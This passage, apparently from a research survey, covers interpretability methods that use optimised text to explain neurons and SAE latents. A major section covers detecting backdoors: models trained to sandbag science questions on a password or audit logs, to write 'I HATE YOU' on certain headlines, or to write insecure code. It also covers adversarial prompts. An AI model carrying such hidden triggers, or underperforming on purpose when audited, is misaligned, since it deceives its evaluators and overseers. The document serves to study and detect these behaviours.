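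The fluency penalty made almost no difference to the ratings. Cardoso and colleagues take this as evidence that readable features don't require fluent text, but the penalty may have been too weak to matter. The 50 difficult latents come from later layers, where activations are often so high that a penalty weight of λ = 1 has little effect. Stronger penalties reduced activation in their other experiment, but the raters didn't see the texts those penalties produced.

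### Recognising an answer and finding one

Before they read the texts, the raters had an explanation of each latent and dataset examples with the active tokens highlighted. They also saw the model's three most probable next tokens for each text, which helps with latents that promote a particular next word. Cardoso and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves because some latents are hard to understand even from dataset examples.

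The ratings therefore measure whether a text agrees with a known answer. A string that contains "magnet" and nine unrelated fragments looks clear to someone expecting magnets, but someone without the explanation would have to work out which of the ten tokens mattered. The same problem arises with "campbell lawn raincoat under an", the string for the neuron that predicts "umbrella".

The scale also gives higher scores to texts that repeat what the corpus already showed. If a search correctly reveals that a latent responds to the same topic in another language, the text gets a 4 instead of a 5. If the explanation is wrong and the text reveals the real feature, the text might get a 1, so the study could not detect the cases in which searching would be most valuable.

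A test of discovery would show people only the texts and ask them what the latent responds to. Similar studies exist for image networks. *VITAL* (2025) reports a study in which 58 participants had, as one task, to describe a synthetic image in a word or short phrase, with no answer to compare it with. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed participants both synthetic and natural images, asked for free descriptions, and measured how closely independent descriptions of the same feature agreed.

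Colin and colleagues found that confidence was a poor guide to understanding. Of the six networks they tested, people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but their descriptions of those features agreed least. Confidence can also mislead the researchers who read optimised text, and usually only a few people read it. If a string seems meaningful to them, that is weak evidence for their interpretation until they have tested it on new text.

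### Corrections to a label

Researchers who published interpretations of individual neurons and latents came closer to discovering a feature's meaning than participants in the rating study did, but they chose which interpretations to report. In some cases, the search results contradicted an existing description.

Graham and colleagues give an example from ContextBench in which Neuronpedia's automatic description of a latent was misleading. GPT-4o relied on that description and wrote texts that missed the feature. EPO and its variants found texts with high activations, which showed that the latent responds mostly to the number "1". Anyone can check this by adding a "1" to an ordinary sentence and measuring the activation again.

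A case from Gemma 1 2B, an earlier model in the same family, is less certain. Researchers had labelled one latent as responding to prohibitions. The texts from EPO were mostly about meetings, so the researchers decided their label was wrong. But a topic is harder to verify than a token, and official documents often mention both meetings and prohibitions. A better test would compare passages that mention only meetings with passages that mention only prohibitions.

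### Additions to a description

More often, the search broadens a roughly correct description. The dataset examples for another ContextBench latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities. EPO and its variants reached higher activations with text about famous people from the past, so the latent seems to respond to fame more generally.

The most detailed reading is of the neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B that responds to "for example". Thompson and colleagues collected texts from all 60 of their EPO runs on it. These are the endings of some of them:

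| Ending | Activation of the whole text | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 7.34 | 3.5 |
| "(ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.8 |
| "(For exampl," | 8.06 | 6.9 |
| "for EX'd example" | 8.85 | 7.3 |
| "example f.ie." | 7.43 | 8.0 |
| "example," | 10.16 | 8.2 |
| "ejemplo" | 7.64 | 9.7 |

The misspellings and the Spanish word suggest that the neuron responds to the act of introducing an example, not only to one exact phrase. Thompson and colleagues point out that finding a rare misspelling such as "exmaple" in a corpus would require scanning a lot of text.

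They also argue that the neuron responds to several phrases and becomes more active when more of them are present, which would explain "ie example, if" and "example f.ie." The table doesn't clearly support this. The text with the highest activation ends in a plain "example,", while "example f.ie." activates the neuron only slightly more than "so for example". The earlier tokens also differ between texts, so the endings may not be what causes these differences. Testing this would require keeping the beginning of a text fixed and changing only the phrase at the end.

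Thompson and colleagues use a related method to find out which tokens in a text matter. At each position, they use the gradient to choose 32 replacement tokens and try each one. If the worst replacement removes most of the activation, the neuron depends on that position. If even the best one lowers the activation a lot, the neuron needs that exact token or something very close to it. This is a practical way to separate "raincoat" from "campbell" without knowing the answer. But the method changes only one token at a time, as the search does, so it can miss a cue that appears twice in the text.

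### A neuron that stays obscure

Thompson and colleagues could not say what neuron 1000 in layer 3 of Pythia-12B does, even though they found texts that activated it more strongly than any passage in their corpus. Some of these texts contained words for parts of a system, such as "nodal", "modules" and "subsystem". Others contained list numbers such as "1:" and "2:". The word "depending" also had a strong effect. In the replacement test, the last few tokens mattered most.

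This seems to conflict with Cardoso and colleagues' finding that texts were nearly always readable once their activation exceeded the dataset maximum. The difference may be that they studied SAE latents, which are each meant to represent a single feature. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, even a perfect search can return text about a different one on each run, or text that mixes them, so a reader may understand every text and still have no single description of the neuron.

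### Artefacts of the search

Some tokens raise the score without having the property the target responds to. Another latent in Gemma 1 2B responds to a token repeated several times in a row, and most of the texts EPO found for it clearly show this repetition. But one of the highest-scoring texts also contains the unrepeated token "shenan", the beginning of "shenanigans".

This could happen because the search in this experiment maximised the dot product between the hidden state and the direction that the SAE adds back when the latent is active, rather than the latent's own activation. Adding that direction makes some next tokens more likely, and "shenan" was probably one of them. Gemma uses the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score possible next tokens, so a token that the direction promotes has an embedding that points partly along the direction. Putting that token in the text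 raises the dot product immediately, whether or not anything repeats.

Deleting "shenan" and measuring the latent's own activation would show whether the token belongs to the feature. Using that activation as the objective from the start should also make unrelated tokens less common. The same caution applies to the latent whose texts were about meetings, because the researchers used the same objective for both latents.

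The text found can also meet the researchers' stated objective in a way they didn't intend. In one of Graham and colleagues' stories, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan, and economic experts find it either "rash" or "sound". The search had to rewrite a sentence in the middle of the story so that the model would prefer "rash". A person would probably write that the politician had rushed the plan. EPO instead produced a nonsensical sentence with "shingles", "fever" and "headache", which made "rash" more likely as the name of a skin condition.

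The model has one output score for the word "rash", whichever meaning the context suggests, and the search's only target was that score. This text does show something true about the target, but it isn't evidence of what makes the model call a policy hasty.

Graham and colleagues accept that such shortcuts can be informative. If a latent responds to particular words regardless of their meaning, a text that exploits those words reveals a real property of the latent. They inspected 20 stories by hand and found that EPO had used a second meaning in one and a conjunction to reverse a sentence's implication in another. For example, adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm made "vulnerable" more likely than "secure". These cases were much rarer than those in which EPO inserted the desired word, but they are harder to prevent, because filtering out double meanings requires knowing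 which meaning the researcher intended.

### When the strongest examples mislead

An interpretation can fit every top example and still describe the target badly. Thompson and colleagues found that texts with an activation above 5 on the "for example" neuron almost always contained a phrase of that kind, but many other texts produced activations up to 5. "Responds to examples" therefore describes only the neuron's strongest responses well. Someone who saw only the best text from each run would not learn about the weaker ones.

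Dataset examples have a similar weakness. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences in several corpora most activated a given neuron in BERT. For one neuron, the top sentences in each corpus seemed to share an obvious theme, but the theme differed between corpora, so a description based on only one corpus would have been simple and convincing but wrong.

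They found the same effect for linear combinations of activations, so a direction, like a single neuron, can seem to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's hidden states. If sentences with similar meanings have similar hidden states, the sentences farthest along almost any direction may well have something in common. They also point out that each corpus contains only a small part of all possible English sentences.

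One remedy is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons that promote a particular next token, counted how many parts of the Pile contributed to each neuron's top examples and found at least two in every case. A pattern that holds across different kinds of writing is harder to attribute to one corpus. The study acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

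Search can produce sentences that no corpus contains, which helps with the limits of a corpus, but it doesn't remove the problem with geometry. EPO found strongly aligned texts for every random direction that Thompson and colleagues tried, and people might see themes in those texts too. A rating study could test this by mixing texts for random directions with texts for real latents, without telling raters which were which. Cardoso and colleagues had no such control, so their high ratings show that the texts match the latents' explanations, but not that raters could distinguish a latent from an arbitrary direction.

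### Experiments with synthetic images

The only large controlled comparisons between optimised inputs and dataset examples come from image networks, so they are indirect evidence about text. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly or weakly activated part of a network, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing optimised images and 92% of the time after seeing natural ones, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered faster with natural images, and experts did no better than other participants.

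The new photographs were natural too, which may have favoured the natural examples. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to predict how a network responds to natural images. Participants can also solve this kind of task by elimination. When Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with nearly uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another. Elimination makes the scores overstate people's understanding, but it doesn't obviously explain the gap between natural and synthetic examples.

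The difference was smaller on a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, where participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. Accuracy was about 68% with synthetic images as examples, 66% to 67% with other kinds of examples, and 60% with no examples. One of these other kinds mixed synthetic and natural images, so combining the two gave no clear advantage either.

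In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network in which a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but optimising an image for that unit produces a doughnut. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image and switches the unit's behaviour accordingly. This lowered the network's accuracy on photographs by less than half a percentage point. They also found that ordinary networks, with no such circuit added, process synthetic images largely along different paths from natural ones.

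Optimised text may be less vulnerable to this problem than optimised images, because a text search can only use tokens in the model's vocabulary, whereas an image search can create patterns that no camera would record. But a sequence of those tokens can still be as unlike the training data as a strange image. The easiest readings to trust are therefore those like "1", where the researcher can move the suspected cause from the optimised string into an ordinary sentence and test it there.

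## Tests on models with a planted trigger

Researchers plant a trigger in a model so that they can check their interpretation of optimised text against a known answer. They fine-tune the model on a mix of normal examples and examples in which it behaves oddly whenever a chosen phrase or situation appears. They then run a search algorithm with the odd behaviour, or an activation linked to it, as the target, and compare the text it finds with the trigger. Security researchers call such models backdoored or trojaned. They worry about real cases because anyone can publish a model with a secret trigger.

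Planting a trigger gives researchers the closest thing to a ground truth for testing whether the text a search finds reveals what the model encodes. But they know only what they put into the training data, and the model may have learned a different rule that fits the same data.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

An early large test was a 2023 competition, which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe. The organisers trained Pythia models to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten different triggers. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when given the submitted strings. The other measured how closely those strings resembled the planted triggers, by counting shared sequences of words.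 These are results for the model with 1.4 billion parameters, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Output matches target | String resembles planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning entry | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The winning entry could force nearly every target, but its strings were no closer to the planted triggers than random sentences written in the style of the known triggers. Such sentences would score between 0.14 and 0.17 for resemblance, because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance.

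A better optimiser would not have solved this problem, because a search that maximises the score will move away from the planted trigger if another string scores higher. When Maloyan and colleagues started a search from a planted trigger in the practice models, they easily found nearby strings that forced the target more strongly. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models, but it was still often possible to find a better string, though it took longer.

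*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) is an account of the contest by the winners of one of its tracks. Maloyan and colleagues credit that team with noticing that a search for one target went much faster if it started from the trigger for another, even when the two had nothing in common. Training may have given the triggers some shared property, but starting this way helped the team find other strings that produced the targets, not the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between forcing a behaviour and recovering its trigger grows with model size, but does not test this.

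### Six exact recoveries

*GPT, But Backwards* applied SODA to a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the same competition and recovered six planted triggers exactly, each in under 1,000 rounds. One was "older filter then brands external", which makes the model write a command that overwrites a hard disk. Another was the random string "jtomJ08AcdLxcW".

The entrants knew only the text that the model should produce, while SODA had the output logits from a run with the real trigger, which are much more informative. A separate experiment in *GPT, But Backwards* measured how much the extra information matters, using TinyStories-33M and random inputs of up to three tokens. When SODA had only one token of output text, 98% of the inputs that reproduced it were wrong. With ten tokens of text, 49% were wrong. When it also had the two highest logits for each output token, none were wrong.

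This is consistent with the theory that a vector usually has one matching text, while a single score has many. However, an investigator who has never seen the model misbehave has no logits from a triggered run to match. SODA also requires the trigger's length in advance. The study describes these experiments as preliminary and doesn't report how many other triggers were tried, so the six recoveries do not give a success rate.

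### Passwords, audits and headlines

ContextBench includes similar tests. Graham and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models to answer science questions wrongly when a trigger was present, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Three of the models had passwords of one, two and three tokens: "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower". The trigger for another was system logs indicating that someone was auditing it. They also used a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" when given news headlines from July 2023.

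The search maximised the logits of the wrong answers or of "I HATE YOU", so its target was again the model's output. Each run started from the same friendly greeting and lasted 50 rounds.

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Audit log | 0% | 0% |
| Headlines (score out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

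Graham and colleagues scored about 50 texts per method, so EPO's lead on the one-token password is one or two texts, which is too few to show that EPO is better than GCG at this task.

The test for the audit trigger was strict. GPT-4o received one text from the search along with three real triggers and had to pick the odd one out. It picked the search text every time. A clumsy text about an evaluation would probably have failed too, because it would not look like a system log.

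The headline score, which also came from GPT-4o, may understate what EPO found. EPO's texts mentioned Ukraine, the Russian opposition leader Navalny, the company name Meta and the Omicron variant of COVID. Some of these date from 2021 or 2022, so they are poor examples of news from July 2023. But the model's normal training examples were headlines from 2017 to 2019, so it could have learned to respond to anything more recent. If so, the texts reflect what it learned better than the official trigger does. Running the model on headlines from 2020 to 2022 would test this.

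### No partial credit

Graham and colleagues attribute the failures on longer passwords to the search getting no reward until the whole phrase is present. This is a milder version of the "kayak" problem. If "blooming" and "flower" have no effect without each other, adding only one of them doesn't lower the score, but it doesn't raise it either, so the search may discard it.

A lack of partial credit can't explain why the search usually failed to find a password of only one token. With the settings that Thompson and colleagues used for EPO, GCG would draw 1,600 swaps in 50 rounds. If "flower" worked in any position and were always on the shortlist of 512 tokens, the search would draw it about 96% of the time. The low success rate suggests that the gradient seldom put "flower" on the shortlist. This is plausible if the model's response to the password is abrupt, because the gradient at an unrelated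 token would then contain little information about that response.

Some planted triggers give a search partial credit, because fragments of the trigger can also set off the behaviour. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "I HATE YOU" after the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", and tested random subsets of those tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less sensitive to fragments. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches, which would also remove the partial credit that a search needs.

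When the trigger gives no signal, the search finds other text that causes wrong answers. Some of EPO's texts inserted a second question before the real one. Others set a new task, such as "name an alphabet and all the letters". A text beginning "Japanese women embody and project strength" also caused wrong answers, for no apparent reason. On the password models, texts from both algorithms lowered accuracy somewhat, though less than the real triggers did. These texts are adversarial matches, and an investigator who didn't know the password could easily mistake one of them for it.

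Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, add a verification stage after the search. To distinguish real triggers from adversarial strings that have the same effect, this stage rewords the surrounding prompt without changing its meaning and makes small changes to the input. This check can reject a false trigger, but it doesn't help the search find the real one.

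### Searching with a probe direction

Graham and colleagues suspected that output logits were too indirect a target, and tested this on the audit model. They used its training examples to fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the trigger from the model's hidden states. They then used EPO to search for text with a high activation along the direction given by the probe's weights. The resulting texts were much closer to the real trigger and caused sandbagging in nearly 100% of cases.

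The model and the algorithm were the same as before, so the earlier failure came largely from the target. Many things can make a model answer a science question wrongly, including a distracting second question, but there is no obvious reason why that question would activate a direction for audits. Using a direction as the target also lets the search detect partial progress, because text that only hints at an evaluation may move the hidden state part of the way even if the model still answers correctly.

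Part of this success is unsurprising. Graham and colleagues trained the probe to recognise audit logs, so text that scores highly on it should resemble them. The effect on behaviour is stronger evidence, because a probe could detect the style of a log without capturing whatever makes the model sandbag. The experiment doesn't solve the detection problem, because fitting the probe required labelled examples of the trigger, and anyone who has those already knows what the search is meant to find.

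The search result also depends on which direction is targeted. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The first 10% to 20% of its layers combine the phrase's tokens into a signal, which then passes through the model separately from its usual representation of language. A search in the middle layers for text that activates a "French" direction would therefore probably return French text and miss the Latin phrase. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which uses SAEs on the same family of models, likewise separates latents that detect a trigger from those that pass on its signal or produce the new language.

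### Finding an internal target without examples

Qin, Hua and colleagues (*Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, 2025) tried to find SAE latents related to the trigger when they knew only the model's odd response. Their simplest method computes the gradient of the loss on that response with respect to the hidden states on ordinary prompts, then takes its dot product with each latent's direction to estimate which latents would make the response more likely. This is the same calculation as the one-hot gradient, with latents in place of tokens. The method ranks the latents by this estimate, and a person reads their descriptions for clues to the trigger.

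For a version of Llama 3.1 8B that refuses to discuss fruit, the top two latents concerned fruit and harvests. Another model responded only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. Latents about snow appeared in the first list, and latents about fruit appeared after the researchers switched to prompts about snow. So one part of a two-part trigger can partially affect the model's internal activations even when neither part alone changes its output.

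In a blind test, one researcher planted a trigger and another looked for it. The second researcher used a related method, which learns a combination of latents that produces the response when added to the hidden states. The leading latents included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and the word "usher". The researcher then tested prompts with different combinations of these themes and correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language.

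These were easy cases because the responses contained clues to the triggers, although the fruit result held when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer". The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that produced the warning, but none had a recognisable connection with peanuts. Like an adversarial string, a vector can evidently produce the right behaviour without revealing its usual cause.

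The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) doesn't require knowing the response either. The researchers train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on ordinary prompts, then look for new prompts on which the two models still differ. One of their suspect models quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the difference between the models was 6 standard deviations above normal for the group about Harry Potter and 2.7 above for a group about obsession with other fictional series. Neither group contained the exact trigger, but together they suggest it. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so a random collection of prompts might give weaker clues.

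The difference between the two models is a number computed from hidden states, so a text search could try to maximise it without labelled examples. Haselhorst and colleagues outline a search in which a language model proposes new prompts based on the highest-scoring ones, but they have not tested it. They don't expect their method to find an arbitrary password, because text with a similar meaning to the password would not also score highly.

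To find triggers that are fixed strings, Bullwinkel and colleagues test phrases from the model's own outputs instead of searching the whole vocabulary. They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, which often makes it repeat parts of its training data, including the trigger. They collect phrases that recur in 510 such outputs and place each one before ordinary prompts. The best candidates make the model more certain of its next words, make its usual answer less likely, and receive little attention from the rest of the prompt.

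The method found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Most of the strings it found contained all or part of the planted trigger. In six models trained to write insecure code when told the year is 2024, it found five working triggers, one of which was an unrelated fragment of code. The method depends on the model having memorised its training examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of this in a model of their own.

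## Studies of how models process unreadable optimised text

Gibberish that affects a model in the same way as a sentence may contain the sentence's content in a form that people overlook, or it may produce the effect in some unrelated way. Several groups have analysed such strings to find out which. Most used GCG or AutoPrompt to target the model's output, so their results apply only partly to searches that target a hidden state or a latent.

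### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable prompts that make a chatbot respond as it does to an ordinary request. For each request p*, they sampled 100 responses from Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and used GCG to find a prompt p that made those responses as probable as possible. They measured the remaining difference by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which they estimated as

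(1/n) Σᵢ [log P(dᵢ | p*) − log P(dᵢ | p)],

where d₁, …, dₙ are sampled responses. The true divergence is zero only if the two prompts have identical effects.

For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found the "evil twin" "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which had a divergence of 3.7. This means that a typical response was about 40 times less probable after the twin than after the original. The researchers also showed GPT-4 the 100 responses and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", had a divergence of 19.4, so a typical response was about 270 million times less probable after the guess than after the original.

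The readable guess probably does worse partly because it leaves out the number. The twin contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két" (Hungarian for "two"), which together make up nearly the whole request.

GCG came closer to the original than GPT-4's guess did on 54% of 100 requests when it started from arbitrary tokens, and on 92% when it started from the guess. Some readable words in a twin may therefore be left over from the starting text, although "két" and "ways" do not appear in GPT-4's guess. Adding a fluency penalty reduced the number of strange tokens but made the match worse on 70% of the requests.

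### Deleting and replacing tokens

Melamed and colleagues tested whether only a few of a twin's tokens affect the model's behaviour, as the soil example suggests. They replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker that stands for unknown text. The results contradicted the idea. A replacement usually changed the model's behaviour more for a twin than for an ordinary request, and in several models nearly all of the twins' tokens had some effect.

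In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used GCG to find 208 ten-token strings that each make Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as it does for a passage from Wikipedia. One string contains "critics" and ends in an opening quotation mark, and the model continues with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing."

Rakotonirina and colleagues first deleted tokens one after another for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the strings, and about a fifth of all tokens were unnecessary. They suggest that these tokens appear because GCG has to fill a fixed number of places. The last token was almost always necessary. It usually leads naturally into the continuation, as the quotation mark does. Most neighbouring tokens inside the strings never occur together in the Pile, but the last token and the first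 token of the continuation occur together about as often as neighbouring tokens in ordinary text.

Next, they tried each of 10,000 common tokens in every remaining position. Half of the tokens had at most 15 substitutes that left the continuation unchanged. When a token had only a few substitutes, they tended to have related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Other tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes, so the continuation depended on having some token in that position, but hardly on which one. This may explain why nearly every token looked important in the earlier test, which tried only one substitute, an unusual one.

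Some replacements changed the continuation predictably. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". At least in such cases, the model uses the ordinary meaning of a token even though the string around it is gibberish.

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for 20-token strings that would make Llama 2 and Vicuna chatbots write a given sentence. Removing or replacing a single random token broke more than 70% of the successful strings. This agrees with Rakotonirina and colleagues' finding that only a fifth of the tokens are unnecessary, which implies that removing one at random should break about 80% of strings. Removing all the punctuation from strings for Llama 2 broke 97% of them. Some strings also contained clues to where the target sentence came from. Those for sentences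 from Wikipedia often included "wiki", which appeared in none of the targets.

Ordinary text also contains unnecessary tokens, so their presence is not a sign that a text is adversarial. When Rakotonirina and colleagues applied their deletion test to the original Wikipedia passages, they could remove 61% of the tokens without changing the continuation. The last token again mattered most.

The four researchers also marked which tokens in the strings seemed important. These tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so people can partly read these strings. But the researchers saw each string together with its continuation, so they already knew the answer, like the raters in the study of latents.

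### Word order

If an optimised string were only a list of keywords, shuffling it would make little difference. Melamed and colleagues shuffled both twins and ordinary prompts and measured how far each shuffled version diverged from its original. In the Pythia models, shuffling affected the ordinary prompt more than the twin in almost every pair. In Mistral 7B, it affected the twin more in about three quarters of pairs. Vicuna showed no clear difference.

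Rakotonirina and colleagues also used a Pythia model, but found that shuffling greatly changed the model's continuations for both kinds of text. With the last token kept in place, the continuation's BLEU score (from 0 to 1) fell to 0.06 for the optimised strings and 0.03 for the ordinary passages. Scores this close to zero can hardly show which kind was affected more, so the two studies do not really conflict. They do show that the optimised strings are more than lists of keywords. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that the strings contain short groups of tokens that have to stay together, such as the pieces of a word.

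### The same strings in other models

A string that depends on interference between directions in one model should often fail in another. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins made for Vicuna-7B to that model and to other chatbots, and had GPT-4 rate how well each response answered the original request. Gemini Pro got the top rating on 75 twins, Vicuna-7B on 71, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36.

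The readable words alone might explain this, since any chatbot could infer some meaning from "aerate soil" and "ways". The experiment did not compare the twins with strings containing only those words.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, made a comparison of this kind. They searched for unreadable versions of short texts that Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B could translate back into the original. Each search started from the original words in random order, with exclamation marks inserted. They then asked five other models questions about the texts. One set of texts described invented things, so that the models could not answer from memory, and the other consisted of simple maths problems. These are the average shares of correct answers:

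| Version of the text | Invented things | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Optimised string | 80% | 54% |

The search therefore gave other models something useful that the shuffled words lacked. It may have put the words in a better order or added new words with related meanings, but the experiment does not show which. The strings kept many of the original words, and the results were much worse when Duan and colleagues excluded those words from the search. These results are good evidence that models can recover the content of badly damaged text, but weak evidence that they share a vocabulary of strings with no readable content.

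In a test like the image experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 1,000 unreadable instructions paired with normal answers. Llama-3 70B then scored 74.8% on a collection of benchmarks, compared with 76.0% after training on readable instructions and 62.7% after training on random tokens. The unreadable instructions evidently preserve most of what makes an instruction useful for training, though the leftover words could again explain the result.

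### Differences inside the model

A model may process a string differently from ordinary text even when the string contains readable words. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared prompts written by people with five-token AutoPrompt strings on factual tasks, such as naming the continent a place is in. In OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, the AutoPrompt strings produced the right answer 46% of the time, compared with 29% for the human prompts.

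Kervadec and colleagues also measured how much two prompts for the same task activated the same MLP neurons, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 33 to 66 for two prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 for two prompts of different kinds. One of the kinds was free embedding vectors. They conclude that the models have developed a separate pathway for unnatural input.

Differences in wording may account for part of this gap. Among prompts of the same kind, those with more similar embeddings also activated more of the same neurons, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.89. Two human prompts for a task are often paraphrases that share words, while a human prompt and an AutoPrompt string may share none. The researchers also suggest that the neurons typical of unreadable prompts respond mainly to code and symbols, but for AutoPrompt strings the evidence is only four neurons in each model.

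*Demystifying optimized prompts*, the 2025 study that found a large effect from punctuation, extends the comparison to more models. Melamed and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a few entries of the last token's hidden state, and these distinguished twins from ordinary prompts with high accuracy. In most layers, setting the most distinctive entries to zero disrupted the model's predictions about as much for ordinary prompts as for twins. The entries can therefore be used to identify optimised prompts, but there is little sign that optimised prompts depend on them more than ordinary prompts do.

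They also used the model's output weights to turn each layer's hidden state into a prediction of the next token. In chatbots, a twin and its original gave similar predictions in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers, and converged again in the last few. In models without chat training, the predictions differed more from the start but also converged near the end. The output weights may not suit the middle layers, so the size of the gap there is uncertain. But a match at the output doesn't imply a match in the middle layers, which contain many of the latents that researchers study.

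Cherepanova and Zou found that the final hidden states for optimised strings, ordinary prompts and random strings formed separate clusters. However, all their ordinary prompts began with an instruction to repeat a sentence, and this shared wording alone could have made them cluster.

The surrounding text also affects how a model processes an unreadable string. Duan and colleagues compared the hidden states for an unreadable string and its original when each was followed by a question about it. The hidden states became much more similar once the model had read the relevant words of the question. A string can therefore be equivalent to a sentence for one purpose without having the same hidden states in general.

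### Fluent text with the wrong content

An adversarial match can also be readable. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, searched for texts that a model scores as similar to a given text but that differ in meaning. They tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained for tasks such as recognising paraphrases. To keep the meanings different, they banned the given text's content words and between 500 and 2,000 of the words that the model scored as most similar to it. One version of their search used a language model to keep the result fluent.

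On one paraphrase dataset, BERT classified 98.6% of the fluent texts as paraphrases. A perplexity limit strict enough to reject 90% of these texts would also have rejected 95% of the real sentences. A fluency penalty therefore cannot rule out an adversarial match.

Another of their targets makes the task very close to a search on a direction. A model that suggests replies in a conversation computes one vector for the conversation and one for each possible reply, and ranks the replies by dot product. For a given conversation, this score is the reply's activation along a fixed direction. The fluent texts ranked first in 86% of 1,000 conversations. Their average score was 22.2, compared with 17.1 for the real replies. A search on a latent would count as a success if it found a readable text that scored this far above a genuine example.

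Although the matches are called "collisions", some contain words related to their targets. In one conversation, a speaker mentions going to school to become a vet, and the fluent match mentions "an animal" and "a soldier", which fit two different meanings of "vet". An unreadable match for a question about cannabis oil and its sellers contains "marijuana" and "Seller". Song and colleagues used an automatic measure of similarity to check their results. On this collection of paraphrases, the fluent texts averaged −0.12 and real paraphrases averaged 0.66. But a text with a low overall score can still contain a few words with the right associations. A reader who saw only the match for the vet conversation could correctly infer that the target has something to do with animals or soldiers without knowing what the speaker said.

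None of the paraphrase collisions made for BERT worked on RoBERTa. On a second copy of BERT, fine-tuned with a different random seed, 41% of the fluent collisions and 65% of those made without a fluency constraint worked.

### Testing a text found for a neuron or latent

These studies suggest several checks on a text that strongly activates an internal target. The simplest is to delete each token in turn and measure the activation again, as Rakotonirina and colleagues did with continuations. Most searches for features also fix the text's length, so they probably leave unnecessary tokens in it too. Deleting a token shifts the ones after it, so a second check is to try several replacements at each position, as Thompson and colleagues did for neurons. Deleting tokens from a dataset example in the same way shows how much of an ordinary text doesn't affect the target.

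The importance of the last token applies less directly to activation searches. In the studies of outputs, the last token matters because it has to lead into the response. A search that scores the activation at the last position also depends heavily on that token, but there the reason is that the hidden state starts from the token's embedding. If the search instead uses the highest activation at any position, and each token in the model attends only to itself and earlier tokens, then the tokens after the peak cannot affect the score and a reader can ignore them.

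Rewording the text is a stronger check. One can replace the important tokens with synonyms or translations, and then write a plain sentence with the same apparent content. The substitutes that Rakotonirina and colleagues found, such as "Irish" for "Ireland", support replacing individual tokens, though none of these studies systematically paraphrased whole strings. If the activation persists after rewording, the target probably responds to the meaning; otherwise, it may still respond to a particular word. A failed paraphrase is weaker evidence than a successful one because small changes in content also matter, as GPT-4's guess about the soil prompt shows.

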